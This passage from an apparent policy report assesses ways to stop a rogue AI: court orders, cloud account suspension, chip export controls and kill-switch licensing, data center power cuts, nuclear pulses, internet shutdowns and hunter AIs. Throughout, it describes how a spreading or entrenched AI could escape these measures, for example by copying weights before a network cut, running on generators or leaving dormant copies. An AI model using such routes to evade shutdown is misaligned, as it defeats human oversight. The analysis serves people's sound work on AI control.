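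After copies have spread, a court can order hosting companies in its own country to remove them, much as the Connecticut court in the Coreflood case let the government act on infected American machines, but its power abroad is limited. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld a worldwide order against Google, while the EU's highest court declined in 2019 to require Google to remove links worldwide. Neither court could make an unwilling foreign government enforce its ruling. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. These could help one government ask the other for a shutdown, but they don't give anyone the power to order one. Once a system is entrenched, it might have no operator who could obey an order, and officials might fear what it would do if they tried to stop it. The Coreflood case supports part of the verdict for the spread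 phase, but the verdict for the entrenched phase rests only on argument.

In the gradual scenario, orders still work during adoption, when users can switch to another model as they did in June. Orders become harder to obtain once users depend on a system, because a judge has to weigh the harm of stopping it against the harm of letting it run. If a hospital can't operate without its AI, the public interest may favour leaving a faulty system on. A hint of this came in June, when federal agencies and selected companies got Mythos back before everyone else.

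Under delegation, the officials who would order a stop rely on AI themselves. American courts have already faced an early, mild version of this problem. For years judges used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would offend again, and critics documented errors and racial bias. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it in sentencing, with warnings about its limits. The judges could have stopped using it, so the case doesn't prove that courts lose the power to act. Under displacement, a state that drew its revenue from automated firms might keep its laws but lose most of its reason to enforce them against those firms, though no event has tested whether it would lose that reason.

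## Can AI be starved of chips or cloud service?

A developer that ignores an order to stop still needs computing power, which it often gets from other companies. A cloud company that rents data center computers to the developer can close its account, stopping whatever the developer is running there. Governments and chipmakers can also end the supply of new chips. This doesn't stop anything already running, but it limits how much computing power anyone can have later.

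### Closing a cloud account

A cloud company can usually suspend a customer that breaks its terms of service, and a government can force the company to do so through sanctions or a court order. Suspension doesn't require the customer's cooperation, so it could work against a developer that refuses to shut down its own model.

Cutting off cloud service can be very fast. On May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud suspended, without warning, the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. According to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), its staff traced the failure to the suspension within nine minutes of the first alarm. Google restored access to the account ten minutes later, but the disks, machines and network needed separate repairs, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Google had suspended many accounts in the same action. Railway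 calls its own suspension a mistake, and InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had given no public explanation.

The suspension also affected machines that Google didn't own. Railway ran some of its customers' software on its own servers and on Amazon's, and that software kept working at first. But Railway's network relied on a service at Google to locate each program. Once its saved copies of those locations expired, nobody could reach any of the programs, although those outside Google were still running. Railway has since begun removing the dependency, so a second suspension would have less effect. An AI system cut off in the same way might keep running even though its users couldn't reach it.

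Providers take longer when they first have to find out what a customer is doing. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on August 15 and disclosed on September 25, seven weeks after the article, that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, to protect privacy. He said the Guardian had sources that Microsoft could not have used.

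By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit held as much as 8,000 terabytes of data and appears to have moved it out of the country within days of the article. According to intelligence sources, the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The weights of an AI model are much easier to move, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte.

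Microsoft acted more quickly against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because it didn't have to investigate anything. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services within days. Mishra's *Delhi HC to hear Nayara's plea for service restoration from Microsoft* reports that Nayara complained of receiving no warning. Its staff lost access to their e-mail and company data and turned to an Indian provider for communication. Microsoft restored the services days later, after Nayara had gone to court in New Delhi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). A court in the customer's country can therefore put pressure on a cloud company to restore services it suspended because of another government's sanctions.

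All three customers were named organisations with known accounts. A cloud company trying to cut off an AI system running under somebody else's name would first have to work out which accounts to close. If it closed every account that looked suspicious, it would probably make more mistakes like the one at Railway.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also withdraw a model without touching the customer's machines. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that SpaceX had just acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes a cut-off on November 12, about eleven weeks later, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of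 service, and it would not give Cursor any newer models in the meantime. Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

Cursor stood to lose little. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic, as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. Users could still reach those models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Cursor also already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI business in July. A smaller company that had built its whole product on one model would have been worse off, and the law might not have helped it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching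 cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those a provider drops.

Withdrawing access in this way can keep a model out of one product, but the model keeps running for everyone else.

### Suppliers that have invested in their customers

Cloud companies have the least reason to cut off the developers with the most capable models. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business train models in their own data centers, so no outside provider can cut them off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, but partly from their investors. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

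Such a supplier would lose expected revenue from Anthropic's long cloud contracts if it closed the account, and its shares in Anthropic would lose value if the company's models went offline. Both developers also rent from several suppliers, so one supplier acting alone would cause serious disruption but probably not a complete stop. A cloud company would most likely cut off a developer only under a government order, or if the developer's model were attacking the cloud company itself. A small developer with one supplier and no investors among the cloud companies is much more vulnerable to being cut off.

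### Who makes AI chips

New chips come from a supply chain in which a few companies would be very hard to replace.

| Step | Main companies | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia; also Google, AMD, Amazon and, in China, Huawei | Customers would lose the best-selling chips but could turn to other designs. |
| Manufacture | TSMC, in Taiwan, for most of the leading designs | Within months, few new advanced chips would reach customers outside China. |
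| Lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon | ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced machines | Existing factories could carry on for a time, but nobody could build many new ones. |
| Fast memory, packaged with the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States | Manufacturers could not finish most AI chips. |

A halt works faster the closer it is to the finished chip. If TSMC stopped today, chips already in production would run out within months. If ASML stopped delivering machines, factories that already have them would keep producing chips for as long as they could maintain the machines.

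Barnett and colleagues propose a global moratorium on new AI chips that would take advantage of this concentration. The chips are made in several dozen advanced factories. These factories are large, expensive and easy to disrupt, so rival governments could check fairly easily that they had shut down. Checking what somebody is computing on chips they already own is much harder. Barnett and colleagues think one country might even be able to impose the halt alone as a last resort.

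### Four years of export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so it has experience withholding them from a capable opponent. Its aim was to stay ahead of China rather than to halt AI, but anyone trying to halt AI would have to deal with many of the same evasions.

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies responded to the first bans by working harder on their own chips, and that Huawei made significant progress but remained behind Nvidia. Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market. American officials seem to have concluded that selling China somewhat older chips would slow its development of substitutes. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind its best, on condition that each chip passed through the United States for inspection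 and a 25 percent duty. Under a rule of January 15, 2026, officials review such exports case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

Chinese customers also rented American chips over the internet from data centers in Southeast Asia that had bought them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that such access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government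 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how BIS has now departed from that view.

In 2026, BIS turned part of its control on chip shipments into a control on chip use. On May 31, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But it told legitimate data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had. A new rule took effect on November 19. A data center anywhere now needs a licence for covered chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of processing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units on the scale BIS uses, or roughly 760 H200s. If a data center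 starts serving such customers later, its operator needs a new authorisation for chips that are already installed.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list and says chip designers based in some countries, including Israel, face immediate disruption.

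It is too early to tell how well this works. BIS depends on foreign operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and a customer can hide behind an intermediary. The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, suggests that enforcement can be slow. US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. In November 2026, officials in Washington were still arguing about why the department had not restricted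 exports to Megaspeed sooner. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. Even when a government has the authority to restrict chip exports and has identified a suspect, it can hesitate for years because it wants something else from the country concerned.

Some of the banned chips may have reached China's leading developers anyway. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. This is only one person's claim, and it doesn't establish how the companies got access to the chips. Amodei estimates that after four years of controls, the American lead is still rarely more than a year. The controls have probably made computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but they haven't come close to starving its AI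 industry.

### The chips that a halt leaves running

Suppose governments did much better than this and stopped all production of AI chips tomorrow. Everything already installed would keep working, and better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year. The useful work they could do after *t* years, compared with today, would be

*(1 − share of chips that fail each year)^t × (yearly gain in efficiency)^t*

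The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that many researchers use as a unit. The total is probably much larger now.

Chips wear out, but slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 failures of the chips or their memory in 54 days, a rate of about 9 percent a year. That rate probably overstates the permanent losses, because technicians can repair or restart some of the failed units. Even at 9 percent a year, half the chips would still be working after seven years.

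A common estimate is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. After two years, the same chips would do the work of nine times as many, or about seven and a half times as many after allowing for chip failures. This yearly gain is the most important number in the argument, but nobody knows it precisely. Other estimates run from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. At 1, useful computing power would stop growing after a halt in chip supply and then shrink as chips failed. At 50, it would grow more than two-thousandfold in two years, and the halt would hardly matter.

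Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the amount of AI compute will grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. With a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms as well, useful compute would grow about 9.5 times a year without a halt and three times a year with one. A halt would therefore roughly double the time needed to reach a given level of useful compute. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical dangerous system that needs 100 times today's useful compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, and ignores failures.

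| When the chip halt begins | When useful compute reaches 100 times today's level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Never | After 2.0 years | None |
| Today | After 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| In one year | After 3.1 years | 1.1 years |
| In two years | After 2.1 years | A few weeks |

Each year of waiting shortens the possible delay by about a year, so a chip halt has to come early. Barnett and colleagues also stress that the effect of their moratorium depends on how soon it starts, but they are more optimistic and think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on existing chips or research on algorithms. A delay that long would require algorithms to improve much more slowly than they do now, or dangerous systems to need vastly more than 100 times today's compute.

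Slower improvement is quite possible. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and they would have to share a fixed number of chips with paying customers. Some methods also help only in very large models that nobody could train without more chips. But companies could speed improvement up by moving chips from serving customers to training, which the arithmetic leaves out. A delay of a few years seems more plausible than one of decades, unless governments also limit what people do with the chips they have.

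A halt helps even less against a system that already exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If each copy needed eight H100s, the chips Epoch AI counted could run nearly two million copies.

### Chips that need permission to run

One way around this problem is to build the off switch into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) collects such proposals for a "compute pause button".

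Under offline licensing, a chip would work only for a limited time or a limited number of calculations. Its owner would then have to load a new licence with a digital signature from a regulator. The chip would check the signature itself, so it wouldn't need an internet connection. If a regulator that issued 30-day licences stopped renewing them, every licensed chip would stop within a month, and the regulator wouldn't have to find any of them. Chips used by hospitals and banks would stop too, unless the regulator could tell them apart from the rest.

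A compute cap limits how large a training run can be. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 calculations as an example of a first ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. They acknowledge that better algorithms would soon make any fixed ceiling outdated. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a regulator would have to lower a 10^25 ceiling to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to block the same level of ability. They suggest that experts meet regularly to revise the figure, using tests of what models can do with less compute.

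Location tracking would show whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

Most of the technology for tracking and controlling AI chips through their own hardware doesn't exist yet. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave both hardware location tracking and controls built into chips their lowest rating for readiness. They considered it already feasible to track shipments through manufacturers, inspect data centers, and control a whole data center with measures such as kill switches. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips. No major AI chip on sale is known to need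 a regulator's licence to keep running.

Chipmakers have a serious objection to changing that. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that a kill switch in its chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep unauthorised chips running, and a saboteur who blocked the licences could shut down a country's AI services. Foreign buyers might also prefer chips without a kill switch, which would help manufacturers outside the licensing country's control.

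Fast growth in the chip supply would help licensing take effect. If every chip made from now on needed a licence, and the total kept growing 3.2 times a year, licensed chips would provide 68 percent of the world's AI compute after one year and 90 percent after two. But today's unlicensed chips would still exist, and they would do the work of nine times as many. Licensing also conflicts with halting chip production, because it spreads through new chips. Governments that halted production first would be left with chips that mostly can't be switched off remotely. They could avoid this only by putting the existing chips in data centers they inspect.

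### When cloud cut-offs and chip halts fail

While a system is contained on rented machines, the cloud company can stop it even if the developer refuses, and the suspension of Railway is good evidence that this can happen quickly. A developer that owns its data centers can't be stopped this way. Once the system is out of scope, a cut-off can still work if somebody can tell the cloud company which account to close. After copies have spread, each company can close only its own accounts, and the copies elsewhere keep running. The Israeli unit's transfer of its data supports this only indirectly, because people, not an AI system, moved the data. An entrenched system might own its machines or deter a cloud company from acting, though this is an argument without direct evidence.

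A chip halt can't interrupt an attack in any of the fast phases. It can delay a more capable successor while the current system is still contained, but the arithmetic above suggests that the delay shrinks quickly the longer people wait to impose the halt. A halt could regain some value against an entrenched system over many years, as its chips failed and it found no replacements, if people still controlled the factories and could hold out that long. Both claims rest on reasoning rather than direct evidence, although four years of export controls show how leaky even a partial halt can be.

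In the gradual scenario, humans could cut off either chips or cloud service during adoption, when customers can switch suppliers as easily as most of Cursor's users could. Under dependence, closing a large AI company's cloud accounts would immediately take down the hospitals and banks that rely on it. Railway's eight-hour outage gives a small idea of the effect. A chip halt should remain bearable for longer because it leaves those services running, but it would later cause higher prices, shortages and losses for everyone who had invested in growth.

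Under delegation, AI systems might decide which accounts to suspend and which chip buyers look suspicious. Google's software has already wrongly suspended Railway's account, but people were still able to correct the error. Under displacement, the states that could halt chip production would get most of their revenue from the firms that need the chips. No event has tested cutting off chips or cloud service in either of these last two phases.

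## Can cutting electricity to data centers stop AI?

Halting chip production doesn't stop the chips already installed, but they all need electricity. The largest AI sites use so much of it that they are hard to hide. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX's AI business, as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts (MW), roughly the average consumption of 800,000 American homes. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that run only in data centers. But cutting grid power usually won't stop these systems immediately, because operators design data centers to keep computing through a blackout.

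### What happens when the grid supply ends

Electricity normally reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines, then passes through transformers that lower the voltage and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that stores enough energy to run the servers through a short interruption. When the voltage drops, the UPS immediately switches the servers to batteries, which have to last only until the backup generators are running. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, describes this process in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel to drive a generator while a diesel engine starts. Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at Amazon, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the facility "keeps computing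 without dropping a transaction".

The durations in this table are typical, and individual sites differ.

| Time since the grid supply ended | What happens |
|---|---|
| A fraction of a second | Batteries or a flywheel take over the servers. |
| Seconds to about a minute | Diesel generators start and take over both servers and cooling. |
| 5 to 15 minutes | The batteries run out, which matters only if the generators failed to start. |
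| 12 hours to 3 days | The generators use up the fuel stored on site. |
| Later | The site runs for as long as tankers arrive and the engines hold up. |

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, sets a minimum of 12 hours of generator fuel on site, and many operators store more. Refuelling is harder for the biggest sites. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a site the size of Colossus 2 running on diesel alone would need about 5.7 million litres a day, or a full tanker roughly every nine minutes. A 20 MW site would need only three or four tankers a day. Some AI sites may not have enough generators for their whole load, since an interrupted training run can restart from its last saved copy.

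If an operator refuses to cooperate, a government that cuts the grid supply and blocks fuel deliveries might wait up to three days for the servers to stop. The operator could send a one-terabyte file of weights elsewhere in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit connection, so officials would need to cut the site's network connection first. If the operator cooperates, its staff can switch off the servers, so nobody needs to cut the power.

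### Who can order a disconnection

A data center's operator can shut down its own site at any time. The local utility can disconnect a customer on grounds set out in its contract or published terms, such as unpaid bills or dangerous equipment. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, can order utilities to cut customers off when there is too little power. Under NERC's rules, it must first bring all available power plants online and use any agreements it has with customers to reduce demand.

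In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* added rules for large electricity users with new or expanded connections above 75 MW. When power runs short, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can have utilities tell large customers with substantial backup either to run their generators or to use less electricity. A data center that runs its generators can keep computing.

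A second provision covers rolling blackouts, when utilities have to cut off some customers to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. Large sites connected after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply, though critical industrial users and gas facilities are exempt. The law also creates a voluntary programme that pays large users to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

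The US energy secretary has a wider power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers emergencies such as a shortage of electricity or a sudden increase in demand. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* let ERCOT direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before blackouts. The order lasted three days and exempted backup power for hospitals, emergency call centers and water treatment, among others. Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reports that PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, received similar authority. Both grid operators could tell data centers to stop drawing from the grid altogether.

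These orders were designed to free up electricity for other people while the data centers kept running. The department estimated that the country had more than 35,000 MW of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). That could power 37 sites the size of Colossus 2, although much of it belongs to businesses other than data centers.

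None of these rules lets an official disconnect an AI system because it is misaligned. They apply when electricity is short, and a misaligned system might use no more electricity than usual. Another section of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order whatever measures are needed to protect the grid if the president declares a grid security emergency, for example over a cyberattack that threatens the power supply. That section could plausibly cover an AI that attacked the grid, but probably not one that was stealing money or copying itself.

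An order to stop the computing would have to cover the generators as well as the grid connection. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose emergency shutdown procedures for every large data center, which they compare to the rapid shutdown built into nuclear reactors. They concede that this would not be enough by itself, because people might get no warning before a disaster, or might respond badly to one.

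### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a transmission line in Virginia. Automatic controls tried several times to restore the line, which caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds. Nearby data centers responded by moving about 1,500 MW of demand to their backup systems. NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of that demand.

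Many of the data centers had equipment that typically switches a site to backup power after three voltage drops within a minute and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid on the third drop and did not return for hours.

The grid then had too much power for the remaining customers. Its frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. Neither change endangered the grid, but NERC warned that bigger losses of demand could, and that a large group of data centers reconnecting at once could cause another disturbance.

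A bigger loss followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, about 3,800 MW of data center demand, nearly 4 percent of the load on its system, dropped off the grid without warning. The voltage rose when the first group of data centers dropped off, and the high voltage then caused a second group to drop off. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

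In both events, the data centers kept computing after they left the grid, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop AI this way. The events also suggest how much load a large grid can suddenly lose without failing. Cutting off Colossus 2 alone would be a smaller shock than the 2024 event. Cutting off every data center in Northern Virginia in the same second would be a far larger shock than either event, and might cause a blackout. Officials could reduce that risk by disconnecting sites in stages, but the AI system might use the extra minutes to do more damage.

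Regulators are drafting rules to keep data centers connected through brief faults. A draft NERC registry would cover most sites with a connected load of 20 MW or more, according to Power Magazine. The registry is meant to protect the grid, but it could also help officials find AI sites. It would still miss some large ones, because a server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts and a site just under 20 MW could hold well over a thousand such servers.

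### Data centers with their own power plants

A growing number of data centers don't need the grid even on an ordinary day. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, finds that the projects going ahead in Texas tend to have their own power and a signed customer. For example, Chevron is developing a plant for Microsoft with no grid connection. In early 2026, the energy data company Cleanview found that projects with their own power plants made up roughly 30 percent of planned US data center capacity. Many of these projects may never open, so the share of running data centers that could do without the grid is probably much lower.

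Neither a utility nor a grid operator can stop a site like this by disconnecting it. But most on-site plants burn natural gas and store little or none of it, so closing the pipeline might stop such a site sooner than a site with backup diesel would run out of fuel after losing grid power. The pipeline company and its regulator would make that decision. Emergency rules are generally meant to keep gas flowing to power plants, so officials would have to do the opposite of what they normally plan for. A site with gas, diesel and a grid connection would be harder to stop than a site with only one of them, because officials would have to cut off all three.

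### A model in three regions

Suppose a company serves a model from Virginia, Texas and Oregon. Each region can handle 50,000 requests a second and normally receives 40,000. Then the grid power and the generators in Virginia both fail.

Within a minute or so, automatic checks find that the Virginia servers are not answering, and software sends their traffic to the other two regions. Each now receives 60,000 requests a second but can answer only 50,000, so one request in six fails or has to wait. The company can limit some users, such as those on free plans, so that hospitals and banks still get answers. It can also send some requests to a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

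The weights remain on the Virginia disks when the power is cut, and Texas and Oregon have complete copies. People in the middle of a conversation may lose their last few messages. An AI agent halfway through a long job can continue elsewhere if the company had saved its progress in another region. Otherwise, it has to start again. When the power returns, the Virginia servers load the weights from disk and resume.

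A power cut in one region can do real harm to people while barely interrupting the AI system it was supposed to stop. A bank that runs its own software in the same Virginia building loses access to it, even though the model keeps running in Texas. A customer whose contract requires its data to stay in Virginia can't simply move to Oregon.

To take the model offline, officials would have to cut power to all three regions, including backup power, at about the same time. That is possible while all three are in one country. If the third region were in Ireland instead of Oregon, they would need the Irish government's help.

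Training is more vulnerable to a power cut. A large run needs many thousands of chips working together, often at one site, so cutting power to that site stops the run. If the company saves its progress every hour and keeps a copy elsewhere, it loses at most an hour of work, but it can't continue until it finds enough chips with power.

### The Texas pause

Governments can also refuse electricity to data centers before they open. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving new grid connections for data centers until they had finished an audit. Large users had asked for 474,000 MW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Abbott was responding to public anger over electricity,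 water and the effects on nearby communities, not trying to make AI safer.

ERCOT planned to audit 250 to 300 projects, a fraction of the queue, with a combined demand of about 200,000 MW (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Much of that demand may never have been real. The chairman of the state's utility commission had said in June that a lot of the requested load would not come to Texas.

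In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, and the first permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* says ERCOT was due to report its findings on December 10. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she has promised a moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules.

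Data centers that were already connected stayed connected during the pause, and developers had ways around it for new ones. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that developers in a hurry consider starting up without going through ERCOT's connection process. Developers could also build in another state.

A pause covering every state and every private power plant would be much stronger. It would work somewhat like a halt in chip production, but it would limit computing less because operators could still switch to more efficient chips. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, an operator that replaced all its chips after two years could do nearly twice as much computing with the same power connection.

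### What a power cut can reach

Cutting electricity works best on a contained system that runs at a few known sites. It can stop the system within minutes if the order also covers the generators and someone is there to carry it out. If the order covers only the grid, the system may run for days. The Virginia events are direct evidence that computing continues after a site leaves the grid. The same applies once a system is out of scope, but a delay of days then gives it much more time to do harm.

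Cutting electricity to data centers becomes a weak way to stop an AI once its copies have spread to many small machines. A thousand copies, each on an eight-chip server, would draw about 10 MW in total, roughly a hundredth of one percent of Texas's record demand. If they were scattered among homes and offices, no grid operator could identify them by their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues doubt whether anyone could shut down a system spread across personal computers. They list cutting off parts of the grid, along with electromagnetic weapons, among the last resorts that need more research. Even a blackout might only interrupt the copies. Gruetzemacher warns that a system could leave dormant copies to restart when the power returns. An entrenched system might have its own power supply, or control enough of the grid to make officials afraid to act. These conclusions about the last two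 fast phases are based on argument.

In the gradual scenario, officials can cut power to a data center during the adoption phase without doing more harm than its customers can bear. Under dependence, a power cut would take down hospital and bank services, as closing a cloud account would, and a hospital's own generator could not restore software that runs elsewhere. If grid operators rely on AI at the sites they disconnect, they might also lose the tools they need to restore power. Under delegation, AI systems might choose which customers to cut off in a shortage, and officials would have little time to check the list. Under displacement, a state funded by automated firms would probably cut off other customers first. There has been no test of power cuts in any of these later phases.

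## Can armed force or an internet shutdown stop an AI that has spread?

Once copies of an AI run on thousands of ordinary machines, officials can't find them by the electricity they use. They could still try to disable machines or networks across whole regions, whether or not a copy is running there. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines two ways of doing this, an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion and a global internet shutdown. It also considers sending specialised AI against the rogue one.

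Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a worldwide cutoff almost impossible, assumed an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He also assumed that the United States has to act alone and at short notice, so he looked only at options that might have global reach. He left out missile strikes on data centers and power plants because a first look suggested that nobody could scale them up that far.

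### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. These voltages can destroy electronics or force them to restart, and a slower part of the pulse can badly damage the power grid. The aim would be to destroy the hardware the AI runs on, or at least its electricity supply.

Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls reduces its strength to about a tenth. Vermeer suspects that large data centers, the most obvious targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive.

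The pulse is also strong only over a fairly small area, about 100,000 square kilometres for each warhead. Vermeer gives the example of covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land:

*(150,000,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 = 150 detonations*

These would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes. A capable AI could use the gaps to prepare.

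An electromagnetic pulse would deprive people of the power, communications and computers they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, it might recover before they did. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack and might respond with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. He thinks that where officials can identify particular targets, measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centers would probably do less harm.

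### An internet shutdown

Officials might shut down the internet to try to stop copies of the AI from spreading further and coordinating with each other. The internet consists of many separate networks that constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Officials could make the largest networks withdraw this information, so that traffic could no longer reach its destination. They could shut down the top level of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Or they could physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet.

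The US government could withdraw the routes only if it controlled nearly all the largest networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. The domain name system looks easier to control, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top-level servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But even if those servers shut down, names would keep working for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and software that already has the numerical addresses doesn't need the names.

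Vermeer thinks that physically shutting down the whole internet is impossible on any useful timescale. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disconnecting the busiest ones would slow traffic and might cut off some regions. Gruetzemacher thinks even a partial disruption could be useful, though he expects the AI to keep spreading.

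Banks, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial plants depend on the internet, so a long shutdown without preparation would do serious harm. It would also leave every copy of the AI running. A copy that had already taken over a factory could keep controlling it through the factory's own network, and people would have to organise the search for such copies without the internet.

### AI against AI

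Vermeer's third option has two versions. In one, programs he calls digital vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. In the other, a hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

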